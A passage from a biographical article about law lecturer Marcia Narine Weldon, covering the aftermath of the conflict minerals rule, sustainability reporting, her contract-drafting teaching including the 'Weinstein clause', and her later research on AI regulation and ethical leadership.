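The business groups won only part of their lawsuit. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their attack on the SEC's cost-benefit analysis and upheld most of the rule, so companies still had to report on their minerals. But the court held that forcing a company to declare that its products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free" violated the company's freedom of speech. It reaffirmed that holding in 2015.

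The SEC then weakened the rule further. In early 2017 its acting chairman, Michael Piwowar, invited comments on whether to reconsider how the agency applied it. Aronson (2017), a writer who had followed eastern Congo for 30 years and whom Narine had cited as a critic of the law, thanked him for the opportunity. That April the SEC's staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported only their country of origin inquiry and left out the fuller investigation. The investigation, the hardest part of the rule, was still legally required, but companies that skipped it faced a much lower risk of enforcement.

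Far fewer companies reported than the SEC had expected. Kavanagh, in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, reports that 1,321 companies filed in 2014 and 1,005 in 2022. According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* review of the 2022 filings, 51 percent of companies initially determined that their minerals might have come from the DRC or its neighbors. Of the companies that investigated further, 53 percent could not establish the origin. Their reports give investors a poor basis for boycotting or rewarding them.

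These figures also count against Narine's prediction of a lasting boycott, which fits the first years after the law better than it fits 2022. If companies had abandoned the region, half of them would not still be saying that their minerals might come from there. But many of these companies don't know where their minerals come from, and the figures don't show how many miners lost work or for how long.

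The evidence on violence is closer to what she expected. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) concluded that the rule had not reduced violence in the DRC and had probably had no effect in neighboring countries. GAO based this on statistical analysis, interviews, and a sample of 100 company filings from 2023. The SEC objected to some of the methods and findings, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

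Gold accounts for part of the failure. GAO reported that armed groups still fight for control of gold mines, partly because gold is harder to trace and easier to smuggle than the other minerals. *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Haven't Brought Peace to the DRC* (2024), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, cites GAO's data as evidence that the rule contributed to the spread of violence at some mines. This stronger claim needs more caution, because gold prices and rivalries among the armed groups also affect where they fight.

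GAO also found benefits. Experts and industry representatives said the rule had led companies to track their minerals better and had raised international awareness of the risk, according to the summary reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Minerals* page. The number of companies filing rose in 2023 for the first time since 2014. So disclosure seems to have changed what some companies know and do, even though it did not make eastern Congo safer.

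Stricter enforcement of the rule in the United States would not have made gold much harder to smuggle across a Congolese border. A supporter could still reasonably defend disclosure in general by arguing that the rule never got a fair test, because the court removed the label and the SEC's staff stopped pressing for full investigations. Narine was right that the law relied on too simple an account of the war, but she was less convincing about what would have worked better.

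### Sustainability reports

Companies also publish a great deal about their conduct that no conflict minerals law requires. In her 2013 article, Narine noted that they had issued about 500 reports on social and environmental matters in 1999 and were issuing nearly 5,500 a year by 2010. She was skeptical of what readers took from them, because consumers who hear that a company bottles its drinks in recycled plastic may assume that it also treats its workers well, an error that researchers call a halo effect. She said the reports generally brought companies some public relations benefit, and cited a comparison in which 90 companies with early environmental and social policies outperformed 90 traditional ones in profits and share prices over eighteen years. That result does not establish that anyone downstream of a factory was better off.

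Investors and campaigners have since asked for more of this information, usually called ESG (environmental, social and governance) information. In a letter to the SEC, the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable (2019), a coalition of 45 non-profit groups, asked for comprehensive ESG disclosure rules and called such information "unarguably" material. Mandatory rules could make companies' reports easier to compare, which would help with the overload that Narine described, but they would not help much if companies reported the wrong things. Hess (2019), in *The Transparency Trap*, identified problems with the human rights measures used in sustainability reports and questioned whether such general reporting improves companies' conduct.

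Narine Weldon returned to the subject in 2022, on a panel for AWWEE, an organization for women who work in water, energy and the environment. By then she was blogging every two weeks on compliance and ESG, and was general counsel of EcoloBlue, a startup her law school described as sustainable. The University of Miami's *Professor Narine Weldon Participates in Panel on Sustainability Reporting* records that she and two recent graduates, Kenya Rothstein and Jordan Rhodes, discussed the law on sustainability reports and whether the reports are effective, but it does not give their answers. They also discussed how people could use the reports to shop and invest responsibly, which she said in 2015 too few people did.

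## Teaching, blogging and work on artificial intelligence

By the time of that panel, Narine Weldon had been teaching law for about ten years. She told the University of Miami that an executive coach she worked with at Ryder had led her to consider an academic career. She already enjoyed training Ryder's executives and managers in the law and researching bills that could affect the company.

### From Kansas City to Miami

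Her first teaching post was at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. The University of Miami calls it a teaching fellowship, but *Author of the Week*, a profile by CALI, a non-profit that publishes online lessons for law students, calls her a visiting assistant professor. Both are probably right, because American law schools often use visiting assistant professorships as short fellowships for practicing lawyers who want to become professors. CALI published its profile while she was in her next job, so it is the better evidence for her formal title. In Kansas City she taught professional responsibility (the ethics rules for lawyers), employment law, and a course on compliance, corporate governance and companies' social duties.

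In 2013 she moved back to Miami to become an assistant professor at St. Thomas University's law school, where she stayed for three years. Her courses included civil procedure, business and human rights, legal issues for startups, and business associations, which is the law of partnerships and companies. From 2014 to 2017 she served on the Miami-Dade Commission on Ethics and Public Trust.

Her start date at the University of Miami is less clear. The university says she has taught drafting, legal writing and compliance there since 2017. According to a later CALI *Author of the Week* profile, she was already teaching a compliance course at Miami and was due to join full time "in the Fall" to teach legal communications. The profile is undated but gives 2017 as the end of her term on the ethics commission, so she probably began full-time work in the fall of 2017 or 2018, after teaching compliance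 part-time. She already knew the school well, having been a mentor in LawWithoutWalls, a program on new ways to teach and practice law, since it began.

Her rank is lecturer, although the university's news articles call her a professor. At most American law schools, professors have tenure or can earn it, partly through their scholarship, while lecturers mainly teach. The University of Miami School of Law uses the title broadly. It also lists as lecturers the chief counsel of the snack company Mondelēz and partners at Sidley Austin and Holland & Knight, and describes them as adjuncts, meaning outsiders who teach part-time. It instead describes Narine Weldon as the program's director and the coordinator of two of the school's concentrations, one in transactional law and the other in business compliance and sustainability.

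### Drafting for the deal and for the lawsuit

Transactional law is legal work on deals and contracts rather than lawsuits. Lawyers often learn it on the job, by drafting documents that a senior colleague corrects. The program gives students that experience earlier, with faculty correcting their drafts.

Narine Weldon, a former litigator, teaches contract drafting from the perspective of a lawsuit as well as that of a deal. A deal lawyer wants a document that both sides will sign and that tells them what to do next. Vague wording can help close the deal but cause a lawsuit years later, so a litigator considers how a judge who never met the parties would interpret each sentence.

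Her example is the choice among "shall," "will" and "must," where she says a mistake could cost a client millions of dollars. Suppose a company orders $5 million of machinery. "The seller shall deliver by June 1" creates a duty, and the buyer can sue for its losses if the machines arrive late. "To receive a refund, the buyer must report defects within ten days" sets a condition, so a buyer who reports on the eleventh day has broken no promise but may have lost the refund. "This agreement will end on December 31" only states what will happen.

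If a drafter writes only "the buyer shall report defects within ten days," the seller can argue that this is a condition and that it owes the late buyer nothing. The buyer can argue that it broke a minor duty, that the one-day delay harmed nobody, and that it is still entitled to its $5 million. Some lawyers keep "shall" for duties, while others avoid the word because people use it in so many ways. Whichever convention they choose, they have to use it consistently and state what happens if someone misses a deadline.

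Clients need different language from judges, so Narine Weldon tells students to write memos and summaries in plain English that a fourth-grader could follow but that won't make a chief executive feel stupid. She says this matters particularly in South Florida, where English is not the first language of many residents, and she expects clients to be distracted or doing something else as they read. In the machinery example, the memo could say, "Check the machines the day they arrive. If you report a problem after ten days, you may not get your money back." The contract would still need to define a defect and say how to report one. She also encourages students to take accounting and tax courses, and acknowledges the irony, since she chose law school partly to avoid math.

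### What a "Harvey Weinstein clause" promises

She has explained the "Harvey Weinstein clause" in detail on the Contract Teardown Show, a podcast described on Law Insider's *Marcia Narine Weldon* page. The topic combines her drafting work with her background in employment law and compliance. Windemuth (2019), in *The #MeToo Movement Migrates to M&A Boilerplate*, found that the clause began to appear in merger contracts in early 2018, a few months after the press reported sexual-assault allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

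The clause is a representation, a statement of fact that one side makes and the other relies on. Law Insider's *K-Notes* (2021), a summary of her advice, includes a quotation comparing the clause to the usual statement that a company faces no major lawsuits. A simple version might read: "To the Company's knowledge, no one has made an allegation of sexual harassment against any officer of the Company in the past five years, except as listed in Schedule 4."

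Suppose a buyer pays $50 million for a restaurant chain built around its founder. Six months later, a newspaper reports that a manager had accused the founder of harassment two years before the sale, and customers stay away. If the company knew about the accusation and left it off the schedule, its statement was false and the buyer has a claim for its loss. Reints (2018), in *Wall Street Addresses #MeToo Concerns With 'the Weinstein Clause'*, reported that some contracts went further, giving buyers a right to a refund if revelations of misbehavior damaged the business after the deal. Recovering money from the scattered shareholders of a public company is harder, so in those deals the clause is more useful before the sale closes, when a false statement may allow the buyer to renegotiate or withdraw.

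Most of her advice concerns how the sentence could fail:

- **"Allegation."** The manager may have complained to a supervisor but never called the hotline or written anything down. Narine Weldon advises drafters to define harassment and also to say what kind of report counts, such as word of mouth to a supervisor or an anonymous tip.
- **"Five years."** This sounds reasonable, but it can make the buyer wonder whether something happened six or seven years ago. Ten years may be too long for the company to find accurate records. She wants the drafter to have a clear reason for whichever period the contract uses.
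- **"Any officer."** A celebrity chef who works as a contractor may not be an officer at all. The contract should make clear which executives and contractors it leaves out, so that the buyer doesn't get a false sense of security.

She also tells drafters to read the employee handbook, ask the human resources department how complaints work, and have an employment lawyer look for flaws in every word. The notes include a warning that "reasonableness" gives the parties "vague wiggle room." The seller may want that vagueness, even if it is a defect for the buyer.

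The schedule is the seller's main protection. According to the law firm Phillips Murrah (2019), a seller who knows of an allegation will try to describe it there as an exception. The buyer can then ask for a lower price or walk away, but it can't easily claim later that the seller hid the problem. Phillips Murrah expected the clause to have little noticeable effect on the main terms of most mergers.

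The clause protects the buyer's money but gives the person who was harassed no payment and no right to sue. It could help employees indirectly, if owners who hope to sell start to investigate complaints sooner. But if the clause covers only what the company knows, a company whose hotline nobody trusts can sign it honestly because it has heard nothing. A careful buyer would want to know how complaints reach management before relying on a schedule that lists no complaints.

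### The Business Law Prof Blog

Narine Weldon has written for a wider audience on the Business Law Prof Blog, where several law professors post about companies and the courts. *If The Court Of Chancery Is Predictable, Why Does Anyone Bother*, an article on a California corporate law site, discusses a post about a Nevada state court order by another contributor, Benjamin Edwards of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas law school.

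She had joined the blog by her years at St. Thomas, when CALI said she blogged weekly. In December 2023, University of Miami's *Lecturer in Law Marcia Narine Weldon Creates Podcast on Life, Livelihoods* also described her as blogging weekly, but in a sentence that matches the later CALI profile almost word for word. The university's account of the 2022 sustainability panel said she posted every two weeks. She probably wrote weekly at first, and the phrase may have stayed in her biography after she slowed down. The blog was still active on November 23, 2026, when Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog linked to a post there about the board of the chipmaker Nvidia. The link did not name the post's author, so it does not show whether she was still contributing.

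In 2023, the university announced her podcast, *Illuminating Wisdom*, which is about life, the future of work and the law. Her guests have included coaches, entrepreneurs, spiritual seekers and lawyers. She is an executive coach herself and is certified in two workplace personality assessments. Her interest in how people behave at work is also central to her recent research on artificial intelligence (AI).

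### A framework for regulating AI

In 2024 she published the article "Establishing a Future-Proof Framework for AI Regulation: Balancing Ethics, Transparency, and Innovation." The University of Miami presents it as groundwork for her later research, but names no co-author and doesn't describe what she proposed. The title places her in a dispute, which has grown since then, over whether lawmakers should try to write AI rules that last.

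The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) called the European law's claim to be "future-proof" an illusion. Machine learning develops in unexpected directions, so a definition of AI that looked broad in 2025 might be irrelevant by 2027. The article recommended mechanisms to track the law's good and bad effects and adjust as they emerge. Gregory Dickinson goes further in a 2026 law review article, arguing that the future needs protection from the law, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *'Law Proofing the Future,' by Gregory M. Dickinson*.

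Both criticisms have some merit, but they apply to some kinds of law more than others. A rule for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power is easy to check but may soon cover the wrong models. A requirement to take reasonable care can last for decades, but it leaves the same room for interpretation that worries contract drafters, and companies may not learn what it means until a court rules on it. A law that regulators can revise would avoid some of these problems but give companies less certainty when they plan.

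An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it does not by itself provide the means of learning from experience that The Regulatory Review called for.

Transparency, another aim in her title, has fared differently in Europe and the United States. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. How much they must report depends on the definition of a serious incident, whose scope the institute considers uncertain. The Weinstein clause raises the same drafting problem, but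 with a buyer instead of a regulator.

American companies can argue that such duties violate the First Amendment. According to NetChoice, a technology industry group, an executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that violate it by forcing AI developers to disclose information. NetChoice cited the order in arguing against a Tennessee bill, and it has an interest in the outcome. But lawmakers have reason to take the free speech argument seriously, because it defeated part of the conflict minerals rule.

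Narine Weldon criticized human rights disclosure because too few readers act on it, and that is a useful test for AI laws too. Incident reports do better on this test than conflict minerals reports did, because they go to an office whose job is to read them and do not depend on persuading millions of shoppers to change what they buy.

### How leaders decide under pressure

By 2025 her research had moved from what the law should require to how people make decisions when it requires little. With a grant from the law school, she was writing an article on how to lead ethically when regulation is decreasing and world politics are unstable. Its working title began "Neuroscience, Behavioral Economics, and AI." Behavioral economics studies how people's choices depart from careful calculation. She wanted to produce a guide for board members, other leaders, policymakers and educators.

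The project concerns how limited attention and reasoning, gaps in regulation, and cultural norms shape decisions. These might combine at a hypothetical company whose managers want to buy an AI system that screens job applicants. A competitor already has one, and the vendor's offer expires on Friday. No regulator requires a test for discrimination. The directors are tired, the system's scores look precise, and nobody wants to be the one who delays the purchase. Even if every director is honest, the board may approve a system it has not examined.

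Ordinary compliance tools deal with only part of this. The prospect of a lower fine under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines helps if leaders stop to weigh it, but does little for directors who don't notice they are making an ethical decision. Behavioral economics can suggest practical remedies, such as a waiting period or a director assigned to argue against the purchase. The value of neuroscience is less obvious. Knowing what stress does to the brain may persuade executives to take the problem seriously, but a board could adopt the waiting period without that knowledge.

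The university says the project grew out of strong interest among compliance professionals, and that several of her students called the class on neuroscience and behavioral economics the highlight of the semester. This is good evidence that the material holds people's attention, but it doesn't show whether the material improves their decisions. Testing that would mean comparing what trained and untrained managers do.

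In 2025 she and Tiffany Archer presented parts of the work at four conferences, in Boston, Washington, São Paulo and Accra. Archer, a lawyer and former chief compliance officer, runs the consultancy Eunomia Risk Advisory and founded the Accra forum. One theme of the talks was that VUCA, a management acronym for volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity, no longer describes what leaders face from AI and global disruption. This is debatable, since the four words are broad enough to cover most of it. A stronger objection would be that the acronym is no guide to what to do.

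In Accra, she said that people used to think of the United States as "the world's compliance police officer," but "that is no longer the case." She saw both room and a need for African leaders to help set global standards, with forms of governance suited to their own communities. Her timing made sense, because President Trump had ordered a pause in most new enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act that February, and Europe had by then adopted some of the most demanding supply-chain and AI laws.

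Still, the United States has not given up the role entirely. The Justice Department resumed foreign bribery enforcement in June 2025 under new guidelines. In November 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog carried a headline about the department's first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which targets foreign officials who demand bribes. A Ghanaian company that sells to or borrows from Americans would be unwise to ignore American law. It may now have to comply with European Union rules as well, which leaves less room for African standards than her remark suggests.

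In 2025 she was writing two chapters on AI for a law school textbook and working with Archer on a book that would turn their research into practical guidance for leaders of institutions. She was also due to speak that fall on how employment law and leadership must change as companies use more AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents raise a problem for a field built around employees, because a company can retrain an agent or shut it down but cannot discipline it as the Guidelines expect it to discipline a manager. Responsibility therefore has to fall on whoever chose the agent and was supposed to supervise it.
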